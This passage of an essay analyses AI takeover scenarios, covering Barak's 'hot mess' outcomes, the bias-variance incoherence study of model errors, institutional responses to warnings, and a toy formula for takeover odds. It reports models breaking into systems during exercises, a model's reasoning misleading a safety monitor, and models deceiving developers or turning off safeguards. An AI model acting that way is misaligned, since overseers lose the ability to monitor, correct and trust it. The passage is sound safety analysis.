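Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, published a similar view in July 2026. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, he sorts bad outcomes into misuse, loss of control, concentration of power, a shift towards authoritarian countries, and a "hot mess" that combines several problems. He guesses that if AI does turn out badly, it will be through a hot mess.

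In his example, people blame AI for job losses, and public anger slows data centre construction. A terrorist group then uses AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack. The US government panics and restricts new models to AI companies and national security. China starts its own secret programme, and eventually one side strikes first because it thinks its lead is temporary. No AI in this story has to be brilliant or want power. People cause the disaster mostly by overreacting, a different kind of incompetence from the neglect Kendiukhov describes.

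Barak considers *AI 2027* more realistic than stories in which an AI suddenly becomes superhuman, but he thinks its scenario has become less likely. Current models show what he calls "bounded misalignment", meaning that they may cheat at a task or break rules to finish it but don't secretly pursue an unrelated goal. If that continues, one AI can monitor another with little danger that they will conspire, and adding monitors makes detection more likely.

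The summer's break-ins fit the first part of this argument, since the models were trying to finish exercises. They give less reason for confidence in monitoring, because Mythos 5's reasoning misled one of Anthropic's monitors without any conspiracy, and extra monitors help much less if they all make the same mistake.

### Would a capable AI be consistent?

The AI in a takeover story usually needs to pursue one goal through months of planning. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) tested whether capable models are that consistent when they make mistakes. It uses "hot mess" to describe an AI whose actions don't serve any goal, while Barak uses the term for the state of the world.

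They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. If the right answer is 10, a model that always answers 14 has a squared error of 16, all of it from bias. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 half the time also has a squared error of 16, but its average answer is correct, so all of its error is variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

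Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. In every setting, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer attempts at the same question were also clearly more incoherent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate, so the pattern isn't only due to harder questions taking longer.

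The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and more erratic ones on the hardest, but the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so the models seemed to learn the goal sooner than they learned to follow it reliably.

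Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. If so, a long, secret takeover would be harder than most stories suggest, because mistakes would build up. Copies of an AI might correct each other, as Agent-4's copies presumably do. In the paper's experiments, averaging several answers reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers, but averaging can't correct an action in the world that the AI can't undo.

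These results may not apply to takeover. Nearly all the tasks had a known right answer, and Hägele and colleagues think the models' training goals matched it fairly well. They worry that if a company trains a model towards the wrong goal, bias will dominate as the model improves. None of the models they tested is among the best of late 2026.

Incoherence is also the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when variance falls. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 16 and a variance of 4, and a larger one has 1 and 3. Incoherence rises from 20% to 75%, although the larger model has less of both kinds of error. A system can also behave erratically while pursuing a steady aim, like a burglar who tries a different window every night.

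Errors were much more consistent when Anthropic replayed its own incidents. After recognising a real company, its research model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If stopping, the right answer, scores 1 and carrying on scores 0, the mean squared error is 0.945, of which 0.893 is squared bias and 0.052 is variance. Incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is therefore only 5.5%. This is one situation and the ten-action cut-off is arbitrary, but carrying on is closer to the behaviour feared in takeover stories than a wrong answer in a science quiz is.

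### Warnings from clumsy AI

Early AI systems may give useful warnings because they are clumsy. A system that seeks power but plans badly should get caught, and people could then improve their defences before a more capable one arrives. Barak expects to see warning signs if the world is heading towards something like the scenario in *AI 2027*. Some people who share Kendiukhov's pessimism also hope for a near miss that frightens institutions into being more careful.

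Warnings help only if institutions respond to them. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain gets a warning about Agent-4 and retrains it until the signs disappear. Later, people dismiss new warnings because earlier fears about AI never came true. In Hobbhahn's scenario, developers regularly catch their models deceiving them or trying to turn off safeguards, but keep using the models because they are so useful. Erratic failures may be especially easy to ignore, because if a second attempt usually works, a failure looks like a glitch rather than a sign of a deeper problem.

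The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face tested how real institutions respond. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and told the police days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Anthropic responded by checking and changing its own tests. Kokotajlo (2026) used the case to warn Congress in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, saying that about a thousand AI agents had taken part and that companies with automated research would have swarms hundreds of times larger.

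The warning had much less effect on the race itself. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that by September, AI leaders were asking governments and other outside institutions to impose restraint because they didn't think they could safely slow down alone. So the companies could fix a testing procedure fairly quickly, but not a problem that required all of them to act together. Barak points out that governments reacted quickly to COVID-19 but slowly to climate change, and fears AI may be more like climate change.

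A simple calculation shows how much the response matters. Suppose there are five warnings before a dangerous AI arrives, and each has a 30% chance of prompting an adequate response. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If institutions are inept and each warning has only a 5% chance, the overall chance falls to about 23%. People may also get used to warnings. If the chance starts at 30% and halves after every warning they ignore, the overall chance is about 48%.

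### What a gap in ability does to the odds

Another invented formula helps to compare these stories. Let *a* be the AI's ability and *d* the defender's, measured on the same scale, and suppose the chance that an attempted takeover succeeds is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

Chess ratings use a similar curve to predict who will win a game. Only the gap between the two abilities matters:

| Gap (a − d) | Chance of success |
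|---|---|
| −2 | 12% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 88% |

An analyst who overrates the AI and the defender by the same amount still estimates the AI's chance of winning correctly. When the sides are equal, that chance is 50%, but an analyst who overrates only the defender by two points estimates 12%, and one who overrates only the AI by two points estimates 88%.

A brilliant AI with an ability of 8 has an 88% chance of taking over a functional civilisation with an ability of 6, and a moderate AI at 4 has the same chance against an inept civilisation at 2. If AI gains one point a year, the moderate AI arrives four years earlier, so overestimating a civilisation's competence also makes the danger seem further away than it is.

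Forecasts of the AI's ability are easier to check than forecasts of the defender's. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that AI progress on measurable tasks was about 65% as fast as in their AI 2027 scenario, and a preliminary update in July raised this to about 75%. Nobody has a comparable score for how well governments are keeping up, so it is hard to say whether the scenario gets the gap between AIs and governments right.

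The formula also treats ability as a single number, which doesn't fit even the fictional Agent-4, a superb researcher whose isolated copies can't keep their lies consistent. The AI's ability and the defenders' ability aren't independent either, since defenders also use AI, and a careless company may give its AI dangerous goals.

If each takeover attempt had a 12% chance of success, ten independent attempts would have about a 72% chance of at least one success. If people shut the AI down after its first failure, the chance stays at 12%. The risk therefore depends both on how well defenders stop an attempt and on how well they respond to it afterward.

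The formula fails completely when a model can cause harm without outwitting anyone, for example by misreading its task. A more capable model might make fewer of these mistakes, but under the formula any increase in its ability increases the danger.
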